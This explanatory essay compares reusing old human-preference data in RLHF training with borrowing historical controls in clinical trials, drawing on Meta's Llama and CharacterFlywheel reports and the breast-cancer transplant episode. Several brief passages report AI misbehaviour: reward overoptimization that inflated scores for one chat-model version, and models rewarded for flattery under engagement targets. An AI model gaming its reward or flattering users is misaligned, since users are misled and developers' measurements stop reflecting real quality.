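# How much weight to give old human feedback: lessons from historical controls in clinical trials

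## Preference data, control groups and the ways old data go wrong

Preference data are records of which of two responses to a prompt a person preferred. Developers use them to train language models towards answers people like, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each record depends on which model wrote the responses, who judged them and what instructions the judges had.

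Sooner or later a developer has a new model to train, many human comparisons from an older model, and money for only a few new comparisons. Human judgements are expensive. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, treats a contract of about $500,000 as small, with the data arriving in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Developers waste the money they spent on the old comparisons if they throw them away, but if they give each one the same weight as a new comparison, they assume that nothing important has changed.

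Clinical statisticians have faced a similar choice since the 1970s. A new drug trial needs a comparison group, and past trials have left records of patients who received the comparison treatment. A trial that reuses the records of these patients, called historical controls, can recruit fewer new patients. Statisticians call this reuse borrowing, and they have developed several ways to give a past patient less weight than a new one. No published work appears to apply these methods to preference training by name. Most of the links between the two fields are therefore analogies, but one is exact and follows from how preference training works.

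### How preference training works

Training usually starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. RLHF researchers call this model the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. For each prompt, the developer samples two responses and shows them to a person, who picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset with participants in 75 countries. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer.

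A choice like that shows which response is better but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, fills the gap by giving every response a hidden score r and turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, A wins 73% of the time, and the model treats the other 27% of choices as ordinary noise. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts.

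A reward model learns these scores. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so training changes the model more when the person's choice was one it had rated unlikely.

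The sum of those losses is the negative log-likelihood of the data, the same kind of quantity a statistician minimizes when estimating a recovery rate from patients' outcomes. Any method that reduces the weight of past patients in a likelihood can therefore reduce the weight of old comparisons in the loss, term by term. The mathematics does not establish whether an old comparison resembles an old patient closely enough for the same weight to make sense.

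Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, so that the quantity to maximize for a prompt x and a response y is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy gives 20 times as often as the starting model did loses 0.3 points of reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI experiment with this loop, gives several reasons for the penalty. One matters for old data. The reward model has learned only from the starting model's responses, and the penalty keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Outside that range,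 the scores can keep rising after true quality has stopped improving, which researchers call overoptimization.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result: the best policy under the penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry compares two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

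−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it has a larger effect on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. The standard recipe assumes that the responses came from π₀. When they introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues recognized that people would rather reuse public datasets. Where they did not have the model that wrote the responses, they first trained a stand-in on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

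### What a control group is for

The simplest randomized trial assigns patients at random to one of two arms. One arm receives the new treatment, and the other receives a placebo or an existing treatment. The comparison arm shows what would have happened to the treated patients without the new treatment. This is hard to know otherwise, because patients recover on their own, take other drugs, and report feeling better when they expect to.

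ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, defines a concurrent control group as one drawn from the same population as the treated group, in the same trial and over the same period. Random assignment guards against systematic differences between the arms, including in things nobody thought to measure. If hospital care improves halfway through the trial, it improves for both arms. Historical controls lack this protection. ICH notes that untreated historical groups tend to do worse than similar-looking control groups in randomized trials, possibly because trials admit patients who are less sick. Comparing a new treatment with a historical group therefore tends to make the treatment look better than it is.

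A clinical trial's type I error rate is the probability of declaring an ineffective treatment effective. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives 2.5% as the usual limit. A trial's power is the probability of detecting a real effect, and the FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives 80% or 90% as the conventional target.

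A trial's power depends heavily on the number of patients. If 30% of patients recover on the old treatment and 50% on the new one, a trial with 100 patients in each arm that keeps to the 2.5% limit has a little over an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each arm, the chance drops to slightly over 50%, which makes adding a few hundred past controls very attractive.

Preference training has no formal equivalent of these two errors. But a developer makes something like a type I error if they release a new model because an outdated reward model scores it higher, when users actually like it less.

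### Three ways for feedback to go stale

Stale feedback is preference data from an earlier model, an earlier time or earlier instructions. It can mislead for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

**Response shift.** The current model's responses differ from those that people labelled, though people would still judge any given pair the same way. The old labels can therefore provide very little information about the current responses. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model that had learned only from labels on the original model's responses. For another, they kept collecting fresh labels on the policy's current responses and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. On short style tasks, such as continuing a story in a positive tone, the two policies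 did about equally well, so response shift does not always do damage. Style may need very little data.

**Judgement drift** occurs when the same pair of responses would now get a different verdict because people, instructions or circumstances have changed. In the South African question, for example, a well-informed person in 2017 would have picked the first answer, because Zuma held office until February 2018. A developer can also cause drift overnight by rewriting the labelling instructions.

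Clinical trials have a similar problem. FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), another draft, describes genetic disorders that doctors once recognized by their symptoms and now find earlier with a test. Past patients were diagnosed later, so they lived for a shorter time after diagnosis. If they serve as the control group, a new drug can seem to prolong life when it does nothing. The draft also warns that it is difficult to correct for changes over time with statistical analysis alone.

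**A model that has overtaken its data.** Here the old verdict is still right, but the preferred answer is no longer good enough for the model to copy. A teacher's corrected version of a first-year essay is still better than the original, but a final-year student who imitates it will write worse than she already does. She might still learn something from its punctuation. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machine translation from Amazon, formally defines this as the case where, on a sizeable share of examples, the preferred answer beats the current model on a few dimensions of quality and loses to it on the rest.

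The problem comes from treating the preferred answer as a target. As Lambert points out, that answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. DPO controls the gap between the two answers but not their absolute probabilities, so it can make an inferior answer more likely while ranking the pair correctly. Sampling new responses from the current model, a common remedy for response shift, doesn't help because it doesn't improve the old corrections. Clinical trials have no close counterpart to this problem because they use control groups for comparison, not as targets to imitate.

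Off-population feedback comes from people who differ from those the model is meant to serve, and even a day-old comparison can have this problem. The trial equivalent is a control group from another hospital in the same year. Off-population feedback has an effect similar to judgement drift, because the intended users would judge the same pair differently. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences between annotators can bias the reward estimates and leave the policy poorly matched to its target population.

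*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that reward models for a Meta chat system predicted people's choices in later batches of data with 50% to 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. From that figure alone, a developer cannot tell whether the responses had changed, people's preferences had changed, or the labels had been noisy all along.

One sensible check is to have today's labellers judge a sample of the old pairs. ICH suggests a similar check in trials, where independent reviewers reassess the outcomes of past and current patients by common criteria, without knowing which group a patient belongs to. People disagree even when nothing has changed, so the check needs a baseline. When choosing the best of four responses, where guessing would give 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time on Reddit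 summaries and 38% on sentiment.

### More old data, same bias

Old data help by reducing random error. They may also add bias, and the bias does not shrink as the pile grows.

In an invented example, a developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two correct answers. The rate is 50% in 500 new comparisons, with a standard error of about 2 points, and 60% in 10,000 old ones. Pooling all the comparisons with equal weight gives 59.5%, with a standard error of half a point. If the true rate is now 50%, the pooled estimate is nearly ten points too high, even though it is much more precise than the estimate from the new data alone. With 100,000 old comparisons, the pooled estimate would be 59.95%.

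The same thing happens to false positives in trials. *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024) simulates a trial with a 10% limit on type I error and past controls, 30% of whom responded to treatment. The columns below show what happens when the analysis adds the equivalent of 45, 90 or 180 past controls without allowing for differences between old and new patients.

| Response rate of current controls | Type I error, 45 borrowed | 90 borrowed | 180 borrowed |
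|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 30% (no change) | 9.7% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 35% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 23.8% |

In the middle row, borrowing does almost no harm: false positives stay near 10%, and power rises from 88.9% with 45 borrowed patients to 92.5% with 180. The response rate in the bottom row differs by only five percentage points, but there each addition of old patients makes a false positive more likely, because they lower the apparent performance of the control arm and make an ineffective drug look good by comparison. In the top row, the bias runs in the opposite direction and makes a drug that works harder to recognize.

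In its draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the FDA asks trial sponsors to consider whether the populations match, whether investigators measured outcomes in the same way, how recent the data are, and whether standard care has changed before they borrow data. Most of this list applies by analogy to preference data, with labellers in place of patients and labelling instructions in place of measurement. The list doesn't cover the case where a model has become better than the responses in its preference data.

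The draft also warns that borrowing too much can overwhelm the new results, whatever they are, and that borrowing too little means recruiting more patients. The best weight lies somewhere between ignoring old data and counting them in full, and it depends on how large the bias is compared with the random error. The developer seldom knows the bias, and measuring it requires the same fresh labels that were too expensive to collect.

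## Fifteen generations of a Meta chat model: how quickly preference data age

Developers publish little about how they collect preference data. Lambert calls it one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and adds that the need for data from the current family of models is not well documented. Three papers from Meta provide some of the missing information. The latest reports how well a reward model predicts human choices in batches collected later than its training data.

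### Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gathered comparisons for an early chat model in 14 weekly batches. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last held 249,356. Annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses from different versions of the model, and rated how much better it was. Before each new round of training, the team collected labels on the latest version, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of response it has not seen. The team did not publish a measurement of how quickly accuracy fell.

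Meta's team still kept the old data. They even kept public preference datasets built from other models' responses, because they had seen no harm from them. When they fine-tuned their third RLHF version only on responses sampled from the second, it became worse at writing rhyming poems. They fixed this by bringing back the best responses from all earlier versions.

The Llama 2 batches also show why falling accuracy is hard to interpret. As the model improved, annotators rated more pairs as nearly equal, and the team asked them for harder prompts. Both changes can lower a reward model's measured accuracy even if every old label is still right. Touvron and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where one response was significantly better, 67.5% where it was better, 60.9% where it was slightly better, and 54.7% where the difference was negligible.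 If a batch contained these four kinds of pair in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10%, accuracy would be about 70%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be about 62%, even with the same reward model and the same annotator standards.

Llama 3 followed a year later with six rounds of collection and training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had, but used only the latest batches for DPO. In clinical trial terms, old comparisons had full weight in reward modeling and none in DPO. Meta's reason was that recent pairs are closer to what the current policy would produce. This matters more for DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs, than for a reward model. Meta also dropped pairs that annotators had rated as close, which removed many of the near-ties that had caused problems for Llama 2.

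### The CharacterFlywheel cycle

*CharacterFlywheel* describes the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for company or entertainment. Meta built 15 versions of the model between March 2024 and March 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

Each cycle begins when Meta deploys a version. The team filters conversations from users and internal testers for privacy and safety, then removes near-duplicates and caps any one character at 3% of the sample. Annotators compare pairs of responses and pick the more engaging one. In static annotation, they read an existing conversation and judge only the final response. In interactive annotation, they chat with the character and judge every turn.

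Meta then trains a reward model on all the comparisons so far and uses it to train the next version, mainly through reinforcement learning. It uses DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, with data that include old preference pairs from Llama 3.1. Finally, Meta tests the new version on the public for seven days in what clinical researchers would call a randomized trial with a concurrent control. Typically, a random 10% of users get the new model while another 10% keep the current one.

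The annotators' task changed over time. Besides ranking pairs, they answered structured questions about each response, which Meta revised in response to user feedback, new features such as image generation, and new failures. Meta kept two questions throughout, one on whether the model had refused a harmless request and one on whether it had fallen back on a repetitive template. Meta also adjusted its guidelines after version 12 (V12), released in November 2024, used too many emojis.

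Elsewhere in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's team attributes its success in combining batches to guidelines that it changed only minimally. Both accounts could be true if the structured questions changed while the instructions for ranking pairs stayed much the same. It's hard to know without the wording that annotators saw for each batch.

### Reward models tested on later batches

The team tested four reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. They trained each model on all the data up to and including the batch in its row. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the annotators' preferred response higher, first for static chats and then for interactive ones. Bold marks the newest batch in each model's training data.

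| Newest batch in training | Tested on 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | **72.5 / 60.8** | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | **72.1 / 64.4** | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | **72.5 / 62.8** | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | **74.2 / 66.9** |

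On static chats, accuracy was 72 to 74% on the newest batch a model had trained on and 56 to 62% on later batches. On interactive chats, it fell from 61–67% to 50–55%, little better than guessing.

The September reward model lost 15 points on static chats from the next batch, dated only 25 days later. That drop was most of its total loss. It then stopped falling, and did about as well on December's batch as on October's. A weight that shrinks steadily with age, as some training methods use, would describe this pattern poorly.

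Adding later data changed accuracy on earlier batches only slightly. By December, accuracy on the September batch had risen from 72.5% to 74.2% for static chats and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive ones. Only the October interactive batch ended lower than it began, by 1.3 points.

*CharacterFlywheel* gives no test-set sizes. If each test set had 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on a single figure would be about three points either way. That is far too small to explain the drop on new batches, but it could explain some of the small gains on old ones.

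Meta's team also points to steady progress on all the data combined, where static accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the combined test includes later batches, which the December model had trained on but the September model had not.

### Why did accuracy fall?

Meta's team interprets the small gains on old batches as a sign that each batch captures relatively distinct preferences. That could be right, but the gains could also be small because annotators often disagree with one another. In that case, the September reward model may already have scored close to the best possible on September's pairs, and more data would help little even if the batches captured similar preferences.

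Noisy labels lower the scores. In a separate experiment for *CharacterFlywheel*, three annotators judged each pair. A baseline reward model that had not trained on these labels matched a single annotator's choice 59.0% of the time, and training raised that to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same baseline scored 66.8% and the trained models about 71%. Testing with one label per pair therefore hid most of the improvement from training.

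However, label noise cannot explain the drop between batches. In the October column, the September and October reward models scored 57.2% and 72.1% on the same static pairs with the same labels, so noise in those labels limits both models. The same comparison rules out near-ties and harder prompts as the whole explanation, which the Llama 2 figures alone could not do.

Noise doesn't explain the worse result on interactive chats either. If a fraction e of labels is wrong at random, then

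measured accuracy − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (true accuracy − 50%)

If 30% of labels were wrong, a true accuracy of 75% would be measured as 60%, shrinking the lead over guessing from 25 points to 10. Random errors shrink both reward models' leads by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. On October's static chats, the September model beat guessing by 7.2 points, about a third of the October model's 22.1. On interactive chats, its lead was 0.3 points, about 2% of the October model's 14.4. Random labelling errors can't explain this gap, though small test sets could account for some of it.

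Pairs within a batch may, however, share annotators, characters or even conversations, and a reward model could learn the quirks of these without learning anything useful about preferences. Testing the model on new annotators and new conversations from the same month would check for this.

The best evidence on how judges change over time comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.91 percentage points a month in 2024. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again. Yet when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January.

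Meta's reward models learned from choices between two responses, and that kind of judgement held steady on Arena, so a rapid change in people's taste is a less likely explanation for the drop. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the stronger model's overall share can stay flat while individual verdicts change in both directions, and Arena's voters weren't following a company's guidelines about which character is more engaging. Meta's structured questions are more exposed to changes in taste, since whether a response counts as a template is an absolute judgement, like a "both are bad" vote on Arena.

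**Changed responses.** Each of the four batches is dated exactly a week before Meta released a new version, so later batches could include responses from models that earlier annotators had never seen. Reward models can be unreliable when comparing responses from different models. *CHARM* (2025) compared five reward models' scores with Chatbot Arena ratings. The scores generally rose with the ratings, but some chat models received far higher scores than their ratings justified.

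V12 shows that a reward model can overrate a new model. On user traffic, the reward model scored V12's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate for any version. But in the randomized test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and the amount of engagement among them fell by 2.9%. Meta's team attributed this to overoptimization and set a limit of 65% on future reward-model win rates. That limit is a rough guide at best, because V11 and V14 both exceeded it, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and were among the most successful releases.

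Another experiment in *CharacterFlywheel* directly tested the effect of prompt age. The team trained two policies from the same starting point, one on recent conversations and the other on conversations with earlier versions of the model. Among people who engaged at all, the policy trained on recent conversations produced 10.6% more engagement. A conversation contains the model's earlier replies, and policies tend to copy their style. In one run, emoji use more than doubled even though the team had hidden all emojis from the reward model. Training on old conversations can therefore produce a worse policy even if every preference label is still correct.

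The main cause of the drop seems most likely to be response shift, in both the new replies and the conversations leading up to them. But responses, features, prompts and guidelines all changed over the same three months, so we can't separate their effects using the table.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

Meta could separate response shift from judgement drift by changing one thing at a time, since it has the old responses and presumably the old models. The table shows what should happen to the September reward model in three tests if only one of the two were the problem.

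| Test in December | If responses changed | If judges changed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's annotators judge the September pairs again | Accuracy stays near 72% | Accuracy falls |
| The September policy answers December's prompts, and today's annotators compare its responses | Accuracy recovers, unless the prompts are the problem | Accuracy stays low |
| Annotators judge December's responses under September's guidelines | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers if the guidelines caused the change |

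*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to measure the baseline for the first test. Its 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and most often on pairs with difficult trade-offs.

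A developer could copy this design by repeating some old pairs on the same day. If annotators reverse 15% of their choices within a day and 16% after three months, their preferences probably haven't changed. If the three-month figure is 30%, something has changed. Keswani and colleagues warn that even a real change in answers can come from either fatigue or reflection, and the choices alone don't show which.

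A cheaper routine is to put the same few hundred reference pairs into every batch. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on Arena. They estimated each month's drift from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it from the votes on the model being evaluated. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A developer could not use any of these tests to decide how much weight to give the old data. Meta would need to train one reward model on all the data and another on only the newest batch, then test both on fresh labels. *CharacterFlywheel* reports only models trained on all the data. Those models did well on the newest batch, so the old data cannot have done overwhelming damage, but the old data may not have helped either. Experiments on pooling data across rounds address this question more directly.

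### Engagement as the target

The results in this case depend on Meta's goal, which was to make the model more engaging. Annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each version by how often and how much people used it. People can spend more time with a chatbot because it flatters them, or despite wanting to use it less. The team saw a related problem in its user data. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups risked rewarding flattery. The team therefore kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning, but still aimed to increase engagement.

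The accuracy figures may not carry over to judgements about honesty or harm. Touvron and colleagues found that agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.92 for the safety of Llama 2's responses but only 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness. Safety labels may be less noisy to begin with, and some should last longer, since instructions for building a bomb remain dangerous. Others could become outdated as soon as a developer changes its rules on, say, medical advice.

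## Treatments that looked better against past patients than in randomized trials

Meta tested each new version of its chat model against the current one in the same week, on randomly chosen users. Medical researchers have often started instead by comparing patients on a new treatment with the records of past patients. When randomized trials later tested the same treatments, many of the apparent benefits shrank or disappeared.

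*Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared 50 randomized trials with 56 historically controlled trials of the same six treatments. The new treatment did better than the control in 44 of the 56 historically controlled trials (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomized trials (20%).

Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial. The gap arose mainly because historical controls did worse than randomized controls. Adjusting for known differences in the patients' prognosis, where the records allowed it, hardly changed the results.

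Some of the 44 favourable conclusions may still have been right. Sacks and colleagues warned that randomized trials can miss real benefits when they enrol too few patients, which would make the 20% figure too low. But small trials don't explain why the control groups differed, because random variation in a small control group is as likely to lower the recovery rate as to raise it.

One likely cause is that the two groups of patients differed before treatment. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) examined 145 papers on heart attack treatments. Among papers with nonrandomized controls, 58.1% had a statistically significant imbalance in at least one factor that affects a patient's outlook. The figure was 14.0% where the randomization was properly concealed, and 26.7% where it may not have been. Luck could account for the 14%, since testing three unrelated factors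 at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of finding an imbalance in at least one.

### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Chemotherapy damages bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so patients can survive only a limited dose. In the late 1980s, oncologists began giving breast cancer patients much higher doses by removing some of their marrow beforehand and returning it afterwards. Higher doses had cured more cancers in the laboratory, and women whose cancer had reached many lymph nodes usually relapsed after ordinary chemotherapy.

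*High-Dose Chemotherapy and Autologous Bone Marrow Support as Consolidation* (Peters, Ross and colleagues, 1993) reported results from Duke University for 85 women treated for cancer in ten or more lymph nodes. An estimated 72% were alive without a relapse after two and a half years, with a margin of error from 56% to 82%. In three trials of ordinary chemotherapy, the figure for similar women was between 38% and 52%.

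Peters and colleagues chose the comparison patients with some care. They took only women aged 56 or younger with ten or more affected nodes who had not relapsed in the first four months of treatment. The last rule matters because the transplant patients had to get through several months of ordinary chemotherapy before their transplants. From the most recent of the three trials, the researchers took only women who had received the same drugs at the same dose as the Duke patients had before their transplants.

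The Duke patients and the comparison patients still differed in other ways. To enter the Duke study, a woman needed a healthy heart and lungs, and no sign of cancer in marrow samples or in scans of her head, chest, abdomen, pelvis and bones. After three of the first nine patients relapsed near the site of their surgery, the team added radiotherapy, which few of the comparison patients are known to have received. The analysis also left out 11 eligible women who never had the transplant, most often because an insurer refused to pay. Six of the ten whom the team could follow had a recurrence.

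In one of two 1997 studies that measured how much patient selection alone could affect results, *Impact of selection process on response rate and long-term survival*, Rahman, Frye and colleagues reviewed 1,581 patients whose breast cancer had spread to other parts of the body. All had received ordinary doses of chemotherapy, but 645 would have qualified for a transplant. Median survival was 30 months for those 645 and 17 months for the others, and five-year survival was 21% and 6%. These figures imply a five-year survival rate of about 12% for the whole group, so leaving out the patients who didn't qualify would raise the measured rate to 21% without any change in treatment.

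The effect was smaller in patients more like those at Duke. *Patient selection in high-dose chemotherapy trials* (García-Carbonero, Hidalgo and colleagues) reports on 171 women at a Madrid hospital who had cancer in ten or more nodes and received ordinary chemotherapy. Five-year survival was 55.4% for those who met the usual transplant criteria and 22.7% for those who did not. The criteria themselves created part of this gap, because they excluded women whose cancer had progressed during chemotherapy. Because three quarters of the women qualified, selecting them raised survival only from 49.4% for the whole group to 55.4%.

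Peters and colleagues had already applied similar age and relapse limits to their comparison patients, so this kind of selection probably explains only part of the 20 to 34 point lead they reported. Radiotherapy may explain some of the rest. García-Carbonero and colleagues found that women who received it did better, even after they adjusted for other factors. They also found that survival did not differ significantly between the 128 eligible women and another 39 who had transplants, although 39 is too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

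### What the randomized trials found

Peters and colleagues called for a randomized trial, and one was already under way. Meanwhile the treatment spread. Mayer (2005), in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, attributes this partly to desperate patients, sympathetic news stories, laws requiring insurers to pay, and hospitals with beds to fill. A friend of hers went to court for a second transplant, won, and died six months later from the damage to her marrow. According to Mayer, more than 20,000 American women had been treated by the end of the 1990s. Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* gives a total of about 30,000.

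This popularity delayed the results of two randomized trials. Researchers had expected enrolling 1,000 women to take about three years, according to Testing Treatments, a website on medical evidence. It took seven, because women could get the transplant without joining a trial and risking assignment to the other group.

Researchers presented five randomized trials in the spring of 1999. In the largest American one, also led by Peters, 394 women received a transplant and 391 received an intermediate dose of the same drugs. The table shows the early results, as given in the 1999 review *High-Dose Chemotherapy for Breast Cancer*, beside those from 1993.

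| Comparison | Free of relapse, transplant group | Free of relapse, comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients, after 2.5 years | 72% | 38–52% | 20–34 points |
| Randomized controls, after about 3 years | 68% | 64% | 4 points |

The transplant patients did about as well as before, but the comparison group did far better than the historical controls had, just as Sacks and colleagues had found for other treatments. Keilholz, Suciu and Eggermont (2000), in *What can we learn from phase II adjuvant trials in melanoma?*, attributed the false promise of transplants to this difference. They also described a slower correction in melanoma, where doctors widely adopted a four-drug combination after a favourable report in 1984 and the decisive randomized trial, which found no gain in survival, came 15 years later.

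Control patients in the American breast cancer trial received more chemotherapy than usual, as well as radiotherapy, so better treatment may account for some of their improvement. Transplants also reduced the relapse rate to 22%, against 32% for controls, but the transplants themselves killed 7.4% of the patients who had them.

Later trials found much the same. Berry and colleagues combined 15 randomized trials in 2011 and found that transplants lengthened the time before a relapse but did not improve overall survival, according to *Correction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012). One possible exception was women whose tumours lacked both hormone receptors and a protein called HER2, among whom transplants reduced the risk of death by 33%. An analysis of several subgroups can produce one such result by chance. Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity, reports that the treatment caused death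 in about 6% of patients and that doctors no longer use it for breast cancer.

Only one of the five trials, from Johannesburg, showed a clear benefit, as California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* reported at the time. Of the trial's 154 patients, 21 relapsed after transplants and 55 after ordinary chemotherapy. The 1999 review called this result "unequivocally positive". American reviewers then travelled to Johannesburg to examine the records, and the trial proved fraudulent.

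This scandal is separate from the problem of historical controls, though the two are sometimes confused. The South African trial supposedly had randomized controls, so its failure is not evidence against using past patients. The Duke comparison didn't depend on that trial, and Peters and colleagues would have overestimated the benefit in 1993 even without the fraud. The fraud made transplants look better supported than they were. The remedy for fraud is to audit the records, but an audit of the Duke study would not have removed its bias.

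### How a better scan can improve every average

The scans at Duke could have made the results look better without helping any patients. Alvan Feinstein and colleagues had described this effect in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (1985). They compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had better six-month survival in each of the three main stages. But they also had newer scans, which found small cancers in other organs that doctors would once have missed. When the team grouped patients by symptoms, which don't depend on scans, the two groups had similar survival.

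In an invented example, an old scanner classifies 100 of 200 patients as early-stage and the other 100 as late-stage. Twenty of the early-stage patients have hidden spread, and eight of those 20 will survive. A new scanner detects the spread, which moves all 20 to the late-stage group.

| | Survivors, old scanner | Survivors, new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 72 of 100 (72%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
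| Late stage | 20 of 100 (20%) | 28 of 120 (23%) |
| All patients | 92 of 200 (46%) | 92 of 200 (46%) |

The 20 patients have a 40% survival rate, which is lower than that of the other early-stage patients and higher than that of the late-stage ones. Moving them from the early-stage group to the late-stage group therefore raises the average survival of both, an effect called stage migration. If a trial after this change gave a useless drug to early-stage patients and compared them with the old early-stage records, the drug would appear to raise survival by eight percentage points.

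The Duke study excluded women with hidden spread, while some of the comparison patients probably had it. A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if every woman with hidden spread had relapsed within two and a half years, these women would have to make up 28% of the most successful comparison group for removing them to raise its figure from 52% to 72%.

**A changed rating guide** can do the same to preference data. In an invented example, a developer sorts 1,000 pairs of responses into 500 where one is clearly better and 500 that are close. A reward model picks the preferred response in 77% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones. Under a new guide, annotators call a pair close if the responses differ only in style. This moves 100 pairs from clear to close, and the reward model is right on 65% of them. Its accuracy rises to 80% on the clear pairs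 and about 57% on the close ones, but it is still right on 660 of the 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as with the scanner. Some developers discard close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3, so such a guide could also change what the next model learns from.

As on Chatbot Arena, changes in judging standards affect ratings of single responses more than comparisons. If annotators score answers from 1 to 5 and a new guide takes off a point for missing sources, an unchanged answer can drop from 4 to 3. A developer who compares this year's average with last year's would think the model had got worse. In a comparison, one person judges both answers under the same guide, so each answer acts as a concurrent control for the other. The choice stays the same if both answers lack sources, because both lose a point, but it can flip if only one lacks them, and then the old label no longer matches what the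 developer wants.

### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed adding past patients to a randomized control group and set six conditions for deciding which ones were acceptable. Statisticians still use these conditions. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a trial team has applied all six before the paper's calculations begin.

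The table lists a simplified version of each condition with an analogous check for preference data. The last column is a rough judgement, because there appears to be no survey of the records developers keep.

| Pocock's condition for past controls | Matching check on old preference data | Is the record likely to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| They received the same, precisely defined treatment as the new controls | The same baseline model wrote the responses, with the same settings and hidden instructions | Model name, usually; settings, less often |
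| They took part in a recent study with the same entry rules | The data are recent, and the developer chose prompts and discarded pairs by the same rules | Dates, usually; discarded pairs, often not |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | Annotators answered the same question, on the same scale, under the same guide | The guides, probably; which version applied to each label, less often |
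| Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution | Languages, topics, difficulty and annotators' backgrounds have a similar mix | Prompts, yes; backgrounds, only if someone asked at the time |
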